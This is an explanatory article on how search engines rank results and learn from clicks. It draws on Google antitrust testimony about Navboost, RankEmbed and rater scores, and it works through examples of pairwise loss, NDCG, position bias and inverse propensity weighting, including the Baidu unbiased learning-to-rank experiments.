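# Search ranking as a learned system: clicks, advertising revenue and what people read

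## What is a ranking system, and where is the feedback loop?

A search engine is software that takes a query and returns links to web pages, along with other information. The web has far more pages on almost any subject than a person could read, so most of a search engine's work is choosing a few and deciding which comes first. The ranking system is the software that does this, by scoring candidate pages for a query and putting them in order. The search engine then shows them on a results page.

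Early search engines ordered websites in very different ways. *Monopoly Power on the Web* (Sheu and Carley, 2001) surveyed the market when Yahoo still led it. Yahoo employed more than 150 editors, who sorted websites into a directory by hand. AltaVista and Google used software to copy pages and ranked the copies by formula. DirectHit recorded what people clicked and moved the popular sites up. GoTo ranked sites by how much they paid for each click. A large search engine today combines the last three approaches. It copies the web, learns from clicks and sells places on the results page, although it keeps the paid places separate from the rest. Google tells website owners that it accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking.

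The fullest public description of how these parts fit together comes from an antitrust case. In 2020 the US Department of Justice and nearly every state sued Google over the contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. Its findings of fact draw on a nine-week trial and more than 3,500 exhibits. Much of the technical testimony came from Google's own engineers under cross-examination, which makes it better evidence than a company's blog. But the testimony dates from late 2023, and the court headed its account of the system "Greatly Simplified".

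### One query, from typing to reading

The court used the query "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets" as an illustration. A search engine does most of the work of answering it before anyone types it. A program called a crawler starts from a list of websites, reads their pages, follows the links on them, and does the same with whatever it finds. Because pages change, the crawler has to keep going back, and it visits a busy news site more often than a rarely updated one. The search engine then organises copies of the pages into an index, a database that it can search in a fraction of a second. Even a good vacuum cleaner review cannot appear in the results if it is missing from the index.

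When the query arrives, the search engine corrects the spelling, adds synonyms and tries to work out what the person wants, which here is a vacuum cleaner rather than an apartment or a pet. It then retrieves pages from the index that might plausibly answer the query. A common query could match millions of pages, so the system has to stop at tens of thousands. A first scoring pass narrows these to a few hundred, and a second scores those in detail. The top ten or so go on the results page.

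The court reproduced a diagram that shows this process as a funnel, narrowing from trillions of available information sources to hundreds of billions in the index, then to tens of thousands retrieved and several hundred ranked. For each result on the first page, the index holds at least ten billion pages that do not appear there.

The scores depend on signals, which are measured properties of a page, or of a page and a query together. web.dev's *How search works*, a guide for people who build websites, lists keywords, titles, links, headings and text among them. A page's age, the user's location and what earlier users clicked after typing the same words can also count. Google balances many such signals against one another, so a page can be weak on one and still come first.

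The user sees a mixture of organic results, which are links whose position nobody paid for, and advertisements. Google labels its text advertisements "sponsored" and usually puts them at the top. The page can also include maps, flight times, product information and, increasingly, answers written by a language model. The mixture varies with the query. About 80% of Google's queries are noncommercial, meaning that Google doesn't try to earn money from them with search advertisements. The vacuum cleaner query belongs to the other 20%.

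The search engine then records what the user does. This click data includes which results people clicked, whether and how quickly they returned to the results page, how long they hovered over a result, and how they scrolled. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed the user, while a long absence suggests that it helped or that the user left to do something else.

### From counting links to learning from examples

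Google's original contribution to scoring was PageRank, which its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford University in the late 1990s. PageRank treats a link from one page to another as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have collected many votes. In its usual form, the score of page A is PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(B)/L(B) + PR(C)/L(C) + …], where N is the number of pages, B and C are the pages that link to A, L(B) is the number of links on page B, and d is a constant, typically 0.85. With d = 0.85, PR(A) is the share of time a reader would spend on A if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores, but a computer can start with equal scores and recalculate until they settle. In a small test web, a page with a score of 0.04 and two outgoing links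 passes 0.017 to each page it links to. With forty links, it would pass only 0.00085 to each. The calculation doesn't use the query, so a search engine has to combine it with some measure of whether the page is about vacuum cleaners. It also doesn't use data from searchers, only the links that people choose to include when they write web pages.

PageRank's designers wrote its formula themselves. In learning to rank, designers supply examples of better and worse orders, and a model finds the formula. An example might consist of a query, two pages, and evidence from paid human raters or clicks that one page served the query better. The model uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn each page's signals into a score. Training repeatedly compares the model's order with the order in the example and shifts the weights to reduce the disagreement, until the model also orders pages sensibly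 for queries outside its examples. If people who search for vacuum cleaners and pets keep passing over the first result and staying with the third, the weights shift to favour the characteristics of the third page, without anyone having to write a rule about cat hair. The court found that Google's older signals used up to a trillion examples, and newer ones about a billion. Google has not handed the whole ranking to such models. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that the company still exercises "a modicum of control", partly because its engineers find deep-learning systems harder to understand than the traditional signals.

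### Three return paths

A ranking system that learns from what users do influences its own training data, because users mostly respond to the results it shows them. This creates a feedback loop with three return paths, through data, revenue and publishing. One person searching for a vacuum cleaner can set off all three.

Suppose a user opens the third organic result, reads for ten minutes and does not return to the results page. Google logs this. In this data loop, her visit alone changes nothing, but thousands of similar visits become evidence that the page suits the query, and a later user may find it in first place. Navboost, Google's best-known click-trained signal, uses thirteen months of such records. Before pages are scored, user data also helps Google decide which sites to crawl and how often, and the spelling system learns from people who retype misspelled queries. Witnesses disagreed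 about how much user data matters for the index. John Giannandrea, a former head of search at Google, considered click data "not particularly important" there, while the information-retrieval researcher Douglas Oard testified that it helps Google decide which pages to keep. If Oard is right, an unpopular page may be dropped from the index and lose the chance to rank first for some later query, a chance it would keep on Giannandrea's account.

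Now suppose that before reading the review she clicks an advertisement for a cordless vacuum cleaner. The seller pays Google an amount that depends on an auction, which starts the revenue loop. Google Search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the revenue of its parent company Alphabet, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Google spends such income on engineers and data centres, and also on getting traffic. In 2021 it gave more than $26 billion to browser developers, phone makers and carriers under the agreements that made it their default search engine. According to the court, defaults bring queries, queries provide user data that improves the results, and more users attract more advertisers. This loop is slower than the data loop and depends on budgets and contracts. The payments for defaults do not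 show whether advertising income also affects the order of the organic results.

In the publishing loop, search rankings influence which pages people create. Suppose the owner of a review site notices that many visitors arrive after searching for small apartments and pets. She commissions an article on the twelve best vacuum cleaners for small apartments with pets and puts that phrase in the title. Her competitors do the same. Some months later, the crawler collects these pages, which would not exist without the earlier ranking, and the ranking system has to choose among them. People who work in search engine optimisation (SEO) make this kind of adjustment for a living, and Search Engine Journal's *The Top 6 Search Engines Market Share* (2026) describes an industry that built its workflow around Google's dominance. NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?* (2026) describes people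 who complain about search-optimised articles and add "Reddit" to their queries in the hope of finding somebody who has actually used the product. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't measure quality, but it shows how the feedback paths are connected, since a query containing "Reddit" is itself user data.

A page could do well on all three paths and still recommend a bad vacuum cleaner, because the reader can stay, the seller can pay and the publisher can write more without anyone checking whether the vacuum picks up cat hair.

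### How much passes through one ranking

Google handles most general searches in the United States. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia put its share of queries at 89.2% in 2020, up from 80% in 2009, and at 94.9% on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, the only rival that both crawled the web and generated its own results, had 5.5% across all devices.

More recent figures mostly come from StatCounter, a web analytics company, and are not directly comparable with the court's. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) quotes StatCounter's worldwide share for Google in October 2026 as 91.05%. The yearly average has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010, according to MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). For the United States, Search Engine Journal gives 84.13% in March 2026. The court's US figure of 89.2% is a share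 of queries. StatCounter instead counts the visits that search engines send to some 1.5 million websites carrying its tracking code, according to Search Endurance's *Search Engine Market Share For 2026* (2026), so it misses searches that end on the results page. The five-point gap between the two US figures is therefore not evidence that Google lost share.

Counts of this kind can also be badly wrong. StatCounter's figure for ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 80% in September 2026 to under 5% in November (IT之家, *ChatGPT 调整外部链接打开方式引发乌龙，Statcounter AI 机器人市场流量统计出现大幅偏差*, 2026). StatCounter said this was because ChatGPT had changed how it opened outside links and had almost stopped sending websites information about where visitors came from. The search figures have shown no such break, and "about nine in ten worldwide" is probably a fair summary of them.

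The only figures for the number of queries come from Google itself. Think with Google, the company's marketing site, puts the number at more than five trillion a year, or close to 14 billion a day. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025) lists the earlier official figures of 1.2 trillion from 2012 and at least two trillion from 2016. The total is presumably higher now. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but he gave no new total.

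These market shares leave out chatbots. An OpenAI product lead claimed in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume. Tamindir's *OpenAI* (2026) cautions that OpenAI counts every question that triggers a web lookup, that it did not disclose which Google figure it used, and that no independent data confirm the ratio. The SEO software company Ahrefs had estimated the ratio at about 12% in February, using another method.

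### Attention, belief and intention

Because so much information passes through one ranking, people can easily conflate three separate claims: that Google decides what people see, that it decides what people think, and that somebody at Google wants it that way. Evidence for one does little to support the others.

The claim that ranking directs attention is the easiest to accept, because a user shown ten results out of hundreds of billions of pages has little else to look at. But the size of the effect is not obvious. Nearly 12% of Google's queries are navigational, which means the user already knows where she wants to go. Someone who types "Amazon" generally wants Amazon, and the ranking only has to make the site easy to find. For other queries, the top result attracts clicks partly because of its position and partly because the system has put a good page there. To separate the two effects,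 a researcher has to change the order while keeping the pages the same. Clicks are also an incomplete record of attention. Search Engine Journal's *Zero Click Searches At An All-Time High* (2026) cites an estimate that only 40% of US searches in June 2026 sent a click to the open web. Many of the other searchers presumably read something on the results page.

Whether ranking changes beliefs is harder to establish. Our cat owner may read a review, distrust it and buy what her sister recommends. The click log would look the same if she had believed the review. To measure the ranking's effect on her opinion, researchers have to ask for it before and after she sees the results, and compare any change with that of people who saw the pages in a different order.

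A system that learns from clicks can push a certain kind of page upwards without any employee having wanted that. Evidence that someone did intend it would come from emails, meeting notes and testimony. The antitrust ruling does not establish whether Google intended to influence what people read, because the court held that it need not make a finding of anticompetitive intent, and that question concerned Google's treatment of rivals rather than readers. In a middle case, which is probably more common than a plot, an engineer sees in a test that a change will send readers to different pages and releases it because the metric went up, without having particularly wanted to redirect them.

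## How does a ranking system learn from clicks?

A click shows only that somebody chose a page from the results on offer, not that the page is good. In *Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data* (2002), the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims proposed treating a click as a comparison between results. If a user looking for a vacuum cleaner skips results 1 and 2 and clicks result 3, she has probably read the first two titles on her way down, so her choice suggests that result 3 suits her query better than either of them. Under Joachims's rule, a clicked result counts as a better match than every unclicked result above it.

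The rule doesn't rank results 1 and 2 against each other, or result 3 against the results below it, which the user may never have seen. A click on result 1 produces no comparisons. Since users tend to click high results whatever their quality, a click that goes against the existing order is better evidence than one that follows it. Even then, the user has chosen from titles and short summaries, before seeing the page itself.

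### From single comparisons to a ranking

Joachims trained a model called a support vector machine on such pairs. Many later systems learn from them by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model's scores disagree with the users' choices. If users preferred page i to page j, and the model gives the two pages scores s_i and s_j, a standard pairwise loss is

log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

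Suppose the model gives result 1 a score of 2 and result 3 a score of 1, but users preferred result 3. The difference s_i − s_j is −1, and the loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigned to the users' actual preference. Here, the one-point deficit corresponds to a probability of only 27%, and −log(0.27) is about 1.31.

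The training program uses the slope of this curve to decide how much to change the scores. At a difference of −1 the slope has a size of 0.73, so with a step size of 0.5 the program raises the score of result 3 by 0.37, to 1.37, and lowers that of result 1 by the same amount, to 1.63. The loss is now 0.84. A second step changes the scores to 1.65 and 1.35, which puts result 3 ahead. As its lead grows, the slope approaches zero and the pair has less influence on training. In a real system these steps change the weights on the signals, so training on one pair also changes the score of every other page with similar signals.

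The pairwise loss gives a mistake at the top of the results no more weight than one at position 40, which few users see. A ranking metric corrects for this. The most common one is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which starts from a grade for each page, such as 0 for useless, 1 for acceptable and 2 for good. A page with grade g at position r contributes (2^g − 1)/log₂(r + 1), and the sum of these contributions is the discounted cumulative gain. Dividing it by the sum for the best possible order gives NDCG, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If results 1, 2 and 3 have grades 0, 1 and 2, they contribute 0, 0.63 and 1.5, a total of 2.13. The best order would total 3.63, so NDCG is 0.59.

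NDCG is hard to train on because it has no useful slope. Small changes to the scores don't affect it until two pages swap places, and then it jumps. LambdaMART, a method that Microsoft researchers developed, avoids this problem by multiplying the slope of the pairwise loss for each pair by the change in NDCG that swapping the two pages would cause. In the example, swapping results 1 and 3 would raise NDCG by 0.41, while swapping 2 and 3 would raise it by only 0.07. If the score differences are equal, LambdaMART therefore pushes nearly six times as hard on the first pair as on the second, although the same click produced both comparisons. The model is a sum of small decision trees. Training adds them one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining errors.

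NDCG needs grades, and a click supplies only a preference between pages. Search companies usually get the grades by paying people to judge results.

### What Google counts and what it trains

At the antitrust trial, Google's engineers mostly described the ranking system's components and the data behind them, not its loss functions. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, divided the components into those that memorise what users did and those that generalise from it.

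| Component | Kind | User data behind it | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Table of counts | 13 months of clicks | Scores web results by past clicks for a query |
| Glue | Table of counts | 13 months of activity across the whole results page | Helps choose and place maps, images and other features |
| QBST | Memorised links between queries and words | About 13 months | Looks for words that a relevant page should contain |
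| RankEmbed | Learned model | A sample from one to about two months of search logs | Finds and scores pages by meaning |
| DeepRank | Learned language model | A smaller amount than the tables use | Adjusts the scores of the last few hundred candidates |

Lehman objected to the idea that Google "trains" Navboost. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* quotes him calling it "just a big table" of how many clicks each document got for each query. Pandu Nayak described it similarly in a call with Google's lawyers and their expert witness, according to partly redacted notes in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The table keeps separate counts by location and device type, and Google can use it to find either the pages that users clicked after a query or the queries that led them to a page.

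Navboost mainly helps to narrow tens of thousands of candidates to several hundred. Nayak said under cross-examination that it does not do this alone, because many of the candidates have no clicks (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). PageRank and signals for topic and location are also used. Navboost also involves some learning. According to a slide by Google's own expert, reproduced in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), Google turns the click counts into a score using functions whose parameters it fits to the judgements of human raters.

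Glue extends the idea to everything else on the results page. It puts clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes on a common scale, so that Google can compare a map with a web link. A separate system, Tangram, then assembles the page, using Glue as one of its inputs. A faster version, Instant Glue, uses only the last 24 hours of logs, with a delay of about ten minutes. Oard took an example from a Google presentation about the day of the attack in Nice. The query "nice pictures" would normally bring up a block of attractive images, but that day most people typing it wanted news from the French city. Instant Glue could detect the change from their behaviour and suppress the images.

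QBST, short for query-based salient terms, memorises words instead of pages. It learns from past searches to associate "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" with "White House", so a page that displays "White House" prominently becomes a better candidate when someone searches for the address.

Memorising clicks doesn't help when nobody has typed the query before. The table may have plenty of clicks for "vacuum cleaner for small apartment" but none for a detailed question about cleaning a studio flat with pets. Lehman testified that Google designed its newer systems to "fill holes" in the click data. RankEmbed does this by turning the query and each page into lists of numbers. It scores a match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. In a toy version with two numbers, one for vacuum cleaners and one for pets, the query might be (0.8, 0.6). A page about hoovers for cat owners at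 (0.9, 0.5) scores 1.02, and a page about renting with a dog at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.62. The first page scores higher even if it doesn't contain the words "vacuum cleaner" or "pets". A real model uses far longer lists, and its individual numbers don't correspond so neatly to topics. Because RankEmbed can compare meanings quickly, Google also uses it to retrieve pages that a search for matching words would miss.

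Accounts of RankEmbed differ on its training data and its handling of rare queries. Nayak said it was trained on a sample from a single month, while the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its 2025 ruling on remedies, said the training data was an undisclosed percentage of 70 days of logs, plus scores from human raters. Nayak also told the trial that a later version particularly helped with rare queries, but according to the notes of his 2025 call, RankEmbed is strong on common queries and sometimes poor on rare ones. Both claims about rare queries could be true if the model improved results for them from a low starting point.

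DeepRank uses BERT, a language model that reads words in context, and works on a much smaller set of pages because it is slower. Google's engineers found they could break its output into parts resembling their traditional signals. Combining these parts with the traditional signals gave better results.

All of this has to end in one order. Nayak showed the expert how by searching for "james allan umass" and opening an internal debugging tool, which listed the ten links with a score for each top-level signal and a total called "Final IR". Google builds the top-level signals from more than a hundred raw ones, by taking the logarithm of each raw signal and adding the results with different weights:

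top-level signal = w₁ log(x₁) + w₂ log(x₂) + …

With logarithms, doubling a raw signal always adds the same amount. If x₁ were a count of clicks, going from 10 to 20 would help a page as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so an already popular page would gain little from each further click.

Engineers set much of this by hand. HJ Kim, another Google engineer, said in an interview for the case that most signals are "hand-crafted" so that when something breaks, the company knows what to fix. His team chooses curves and thresholds after looking at the data, often using a regression on page content, clicks and raters' labels. One hand-crafted measure, topicality, combines links to the page, words on the page and how long users stayed there before returning to the results. Google measures page quality separately.

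### Why Google also pays people to judge results

Nayak said that Google avoids simply "predicting clicks", although it would be simpler to train one model to predict which result users will click and rank by its predictions. He said that people can easily manipulate clicks and that clicks are a poor proxy for a better user experience. Google has an interest in presenting itself this way, but Nayak gave a specific example of the second problem at trial. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023) records him describing how clickbait headlines do well in live experiments even when the pages are bad. When Google demotes these pages, users look for them, and the change looks like a loss. He said that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks" at the margin.

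Google therefore hires about 16,000 raters around the world. They study a public 160-page guideline document and take a test on it. They then look at the results for a sample of queries and judge how relevant each result is and how reliable its source is. Google averages these judgements over the results for each query, and then over the whole sample, to get its main measure of result quality, the information satisfaction (IS) score, which runs from 0 to 100. Nayak admitted that a point is hard to define, but said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

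One version of the score, IS4@5, covers the first five positions on the page, including features such as maps. Like NDCG, it gives higher positions more weight. The second position counts half as much as the first, the third counts one-third as much, and so on down to one-fifth for the fifth.

Raters make different mistakes from users. A rater in another city, judging results for other people's queries, doesn't need a vacuum cleaner and won't find out whether the recommended one works. According to internal Google documents that Oard quoted, raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge popularity, and tend to undervalue fresh results. Clicks can help with popularity and freshness, as in the Nice example, while raters can mark down a page that attracts clicks with a misleading headline.

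Google therefore trains RankEmbed on both click logs and rater scores, and gives RankBrain and DeepRank a final round of training on IS ratings. Because Google uses the same kind of judgement to train the ranking and to measure it, a higher IS score after training is good evidence that the system has come closer to the raters' preferences, but weaker evidence that users are better off. One of the internal documents describes the score as "an approximation of user utility" and tells engineers to treat it that way.

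### How much click data does a search engine need?

Google's large share of searches also gives it far more click data than Bing. In its 2024 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted a calculation that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect the 13 months of data that Navboost uses. A slide that Oard showed at trial, based on StatCounter's figures for 2020, gave an estimate of more than 13 years. Even the lower estimate means Google collects data about twelve times as fast as Bing.

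The difference is widest for rare queries. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, compared 3.7 million distinct query phrases on Google and Bing and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Missing phrases are a serious problem for a system that relies on a table of counts, which has no entry for them, but less of a problem for a model that can match different phrasings of the same question. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 93% Bing would have answered badly.

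Google's own practice suggests that additional data becomes less valuable. In 2017 it cut Navboost's history from 18 months to 13, giving up more than a quarter of the period covered. It first had raters compare the two versions' results side by side, and ran live experiments that mixed both sets of results on one page to see which attracted more clicks. A government lawyer called this a big decision, and Nayak answered that "in the scheme of things, it wasn't so important". But the cut removed the oldest clicks, which are probably the least useful for judging what people want now. A rival with the same 13 months of history and a twelfth of the users would also have fewer recent clicks.

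The newer models need much less data. RankEmbed uses a hundredth of the data earlier ranking models used and gives better results, and Nayak said in 2025 that Google was training models on 90 or 60 days of data. Google used this kind of evidence to argue that rivals could compete with smaller logs. The court disagreed, because Google still ran Navboost and QBST alongside the newer models and still paid to store the data. Nayak had testified that each additional piece of data is worth less than the one before, although the total value "continues to increase a little bit".

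Google's computer science expert, Edward Fox, tried to measure how the amount of user data affects search results by comparing two copies of Google's ranking system. The "frozen" copy kept its components as they were. In the "retrained" copy, Google retrained six components on roughly as much user data as Fox estimated Bing had. These were Navboost, QBST, RankBrain, DeepRank, RankEmbedBERT and a component that decides how much each word in a query matters. Both copies then answered a sample of queries from Google's mobile users, and human raters scored the results.

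The retrained copy scored 0.113 points lower on IS4@5, with a margin of error of 0.117. The gap between Google and Bing on the same measure was 3.924 points, with a margin of 0.328. Fox divided the first number by the second and concluded that the difference in user data explained only 2.9% of the difference in quality. Even at the upper end of the margin, the loss would be 0.23 points, or about 6% of the gap. In Nayak's terms, cutting the data to Bing's level lowered quality by less than a quarter of a Wikipedia, while Bing was nearly eight Wikipedias behind Google.

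Oard, testifying for the government, objected to both numbers in the division. He argued that the 0.113 was too small because the experiment left out the other places where Google uses clicks, including the index, spelling correction and Glue. Omitting Glue affects the score directly because IS4@5 counts maps and images as well as links. If such features fill the first two positions, they carry about two-thirds of the weight, and retraining the ranking of web links can change only the remaining third.

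Oard thought the measured gap of 3.924 points between Google and Bing was too large. Google trains its components on IS ratings and Bing doesn't, which favours Google on this measure. The raters also judged all results as they would look on a phone, where Bing is weaker; an internal Google document from 2020 described the two as comparable on desktop computers. And when Google copied Bing's results for rating, Bing sometimes lacked the user's location and couldn't show a local map. If the true gap were two points, the measured loss would account for nearly 6% of it instead of 2.9%. That is still small, so the argument about the gap can't overturn Fox's conclusion without the argument about the missing components. Oard also reported a substantial effect on rare queries, but the figures are redacted in the public version of his slides.

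Oard's broadest objection was that Google's engineers had used two decades of clicks to find out what worked. They look for patterns in queries with poor results, change the system and test the change on users. Retraining a finished component on less data doesn't remove what they learned while designing it. To measure the effect of that knowledge, Oard said, "you'd have to replay 20 years of search engine development".

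The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the experiment little weight. It asked why Google had never followed it up, and why senior employees hadn't heard of it, if the company could save money and protect privacy by keeping less data. This reasoning is weaker than Oard's argument, since a company with Google's revenue could sensibly pay to store data that improves its results by a tenth of a point. The experiment is reasonable evidence that six existing components would lose little, on average, with far fewer clicks, but it doesn't show that a company could have built them with so few.

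It also doesn't explain the rest of Bing's deficit. Fox said that he had guesses but didn't know. One possible cause is Bing's index. According to a Microsoft document in evidence, Bing was 25 times worse than Google for results missing from the index. The court also found that Bing had matched Google's quality on Windows desktops, despite having much less data overall. Because the court credited this partly to the queries Bing gets as the default in Microsoft's browser and partly to Microsoft's investment, it is hard to tell how much the clicks contributed.

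The more useful experiment would give a smaller search engine more data and see whether it improved. Oard was asking the court to believe that it would, but when a lawyer asked whether doubling Microsoft's user data would substantially improve its results, he replied that he hadn't seen experiments that could bear on the question (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). The court's 2025 remedies could make such an experiment possible. They require Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualifying competitors at least twice, though not the models themselves or the raters' scores. DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, testified that such data would probably speed up his company's work by years, especially on rare queries. A competitor could test his prediction by training the same ranking system with and without Google's data.

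## Why can a ranking reinforce itself?

Users tend to click higher results more, whatever their quality, which is called position bias. If a search engine that learns from clicks counts these extra clicks as evidence of quality, it keeps the same pages high in the ranking, where they collect more clicks.

Researchers usually describe this with the examination model, in which a user clicks a result only if she looks at it and finds it relevant:

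P(click) = P(examined at this position) × P(relevant).

Suppose two vacuum cleaner reviews compete for the same query. Page A would satisfy 50% of the people who look at it, and page B 60%. The search engine shows A first, where 60% of users look, and B second, where 30% look. A therefore gets a click in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of searches, and B in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. A naive learner that treats clicks as a direct measure of relevance keeps A on top, and the next month's clicks follow the same pattern. More data doesn't help, because a million searches would only measure the 30% and the 18% more precisely. Even if B satisfied everyone who looked at it, its click rate would only equal A's. If the search engine had started with B on top, B would have had 36% and A 15%, so the same learner would have kept the opposite order.

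Dividing each click rate by the examination probability corrects this. It gives 0.30/0.6 = 0.5 for A and 0.18/0.3 = 0.6 for B, which are the true values. In training, the same correction is called inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the examination probability. Each click on A counts 1/0.6 = 1.67 times and each click on B counts 1/0.3 = 3.33 times. Joachims's rule avoids the naive learner's mistake, but all its comparisons favour a lower result over a higher one, so its evidence always supports changing the order.

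In call notes that the US Department of Justice published, Pandu Nayak described how Google had this problem with an early signal, which compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Google found that the link's position biased the measure. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, and a system using the signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer then developed a version that accounted for position. Nayak offered this as an example of innovation that the proposed court remedies could reveal to competitors, so he had a reason to present the fix as successful. The public notes contain no measurement of how well it worked.

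### Working out where people looked

To apply the correction, a search engine has to know how often people look at each position, but its logs record clicks rather than eye movements. If A always comes first and B second, the click rates of 30% and 18% fit the true explanation, but they would fit equally well if 60% of users looked at both results and B satisfied only 30% of them. The search engine can't tell from its logs which explanation is right unless the same page also appears in a different position.

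The most direct solution is to show the two results in reverse order to a random sample of users. Page A then gets clicks in 30% of searches when it is first and 15% when it is second. Since the page is the same, the two-to-one ratio must come from the position. But random swaps show some users a worse order. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh, of the travel site Viator, write in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) that companies plan live experiments months in advance and that managers can resist giving up traffic for them.

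An easier method, called intervention harvesting, searches old logs for pages that appeared in several positions, ideally because an A/B test compared two ranking systems. This works if the changes in position were unrelated to relevance. If the system moved a page up because it had learned something about the user, the page may also have been more relevant to that user.

Click models start from an assumption about how people browse, then find the probabilities that best explain the logged clicks. The position-based model gives each position a fixed chance of being examined. In the cascade model, users read from the top, click the first relevant result and leave. Half would stop at page A, so page B's chance of being seen would depend on the page above it as well as on its position. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* (Islam, Vasilaky and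 Zheleva, 2026) points out that click models need many observations of the same query and page, which rare queries don't provide. Other methods learn relevance and examination together, using each estimate to correct the other, but a mistake in one can distort both.

Petrov and his colleagues used a language model instead. They had GPT-4o-mini rate, from 0 to 100, how well the results of 8,439 searches sampled from Viator's logs matched the queries. They then compared the click rates of results that had the same rating but different positions, to estimate how likely users were to look at each position. Viator shows its results in a grid, and the estimates did not fall steadily from one cell to the next. In the second row, the probability rose by about 10% between the third cell and the fourth, at the edge of the screen. A ranking system trained with these estimates matched Viator's existing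 one on NDCG, and did about 2% better on a version of NDCG that gives more weight to bookings from low positions. These results come from old logs, and the company had not yet tested the system on live users.

Small errors in the examination probabilities can undo the correction. If the search engine's calculation uses 40% as the share of users who look at the second result, when only 30% do, it estimates page B's relevance as 0.18/0.4 = 0.45 and still ranks A first. An average can be wrong for a particular query even if it is right overall. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query that only one person types. She looks at the second result 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the average user. Dividing her click rate by the average overstates the relevance of her second result by a quarter.

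Weighting is also less reliable at low positions. If 2% of users look at a result, each click on it counts fifty times, so a few accidental clicks can change the ranking. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, which brings back some of the bias. Weighting cannot help a page that nobody sees, even a relevant one, because there are no clicks to weight. In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) model this as a cutoff below which the examination probability is zero.

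### The test on Baidu's clicks

For years, most evidence for these corrections came from simulations. Researchers took pages that experts had already graded and generated artificial clicks from a model of user behaviour, often the same position-based model that the correction assumed. It is not surprising that the corrections worked when the simulated clicks matched their assumptions.

In 2022 the Chinese search engine Baidu provided a harder test, with a public dataset of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions. The researchers who released it tried four corrections and found that none clearly beat training on uncorrected clicks. But their experiment had faults. A random ordering of the test pages scored higher than any of their models, and they took their position-bias figures from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users.

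Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the work more carefully. They removed placeholder pages and estimated position bias in four ways. All four gave similar results and showed a strong preference for the top positions. They then trained models on about 1.8 million sessions, with and without corrections, and compared the rankings with expert grades for 6,985 queries. The corrections consistently helped the models predict clicks, but they improved the rankings slightly at most and sometimes made them worse. The choice of loss function and page features mattered far more.

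In a second experiment, Hager and colleagues trained six language models from scratch on a larger part of the data. The table shows their discounted cumulative gain for the top ten results, where higher is better. A random order scores about 6.69.

| How the model learns from clicks | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Relevance and examination learned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page at a time | 7.251 | 6.296 | 7.456 |
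| All pages in a result list together | 8.478 | 7.450 | 7.802 |

The best model used no correction. In the first experiment, BM25, an old formula that scores pages by matching words, agreed with the experts more closely than any model trained on clicks.

This is strong evidence that a correction can fail even when its mathematics is right, but weaker evidence that position bias is harmless. The experts may have preferred different pages than users did, in which case a model could get closer to what users found relevant and still score worse. Only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data. The models also learned from pages in Baidu's top ten, while the test included pages from the top thousand. And because Baidu's ranking was already good, the models may have had little left to learn from its users' clicks.

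The experiment also covers only one round of training. In the two-page example, the naive learner does no visible damage in the first round because it leaves the order unchanged. The harm comes from never moving B up in later rounds. To measure this harm, researchers would have to show users results from both the corrected and uncorrected systems and keep retraining each system on the resulting clicks.

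Several newer methods no longer use a single examination probability for each position. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) estimates separate probabilities for different queries and also uses Baidu's data. Niu and colleagues weight each user's browsing habits by how likely that user is to type the query. They report better rankings than earlier methods on two partly simulated datasets and one real one.

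Islam and colleagues correct for position without estimating examination probabilities. They first train a model to predict each page's old position from its features, such as how well its words match the query. The difference between the predicted and actual positions is the part of the old ranking that the features don't explain. They multiply this difference by the features and add the results to the click model to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. This works only if the old ranking is more erratic for some kinds of pages or queries than for others, which they found in common test datasets. They report that the method beats existing corrections on public and industrial data, including cases where the old ranking was already good, a condition that may have hurt the corrections on Baidu.

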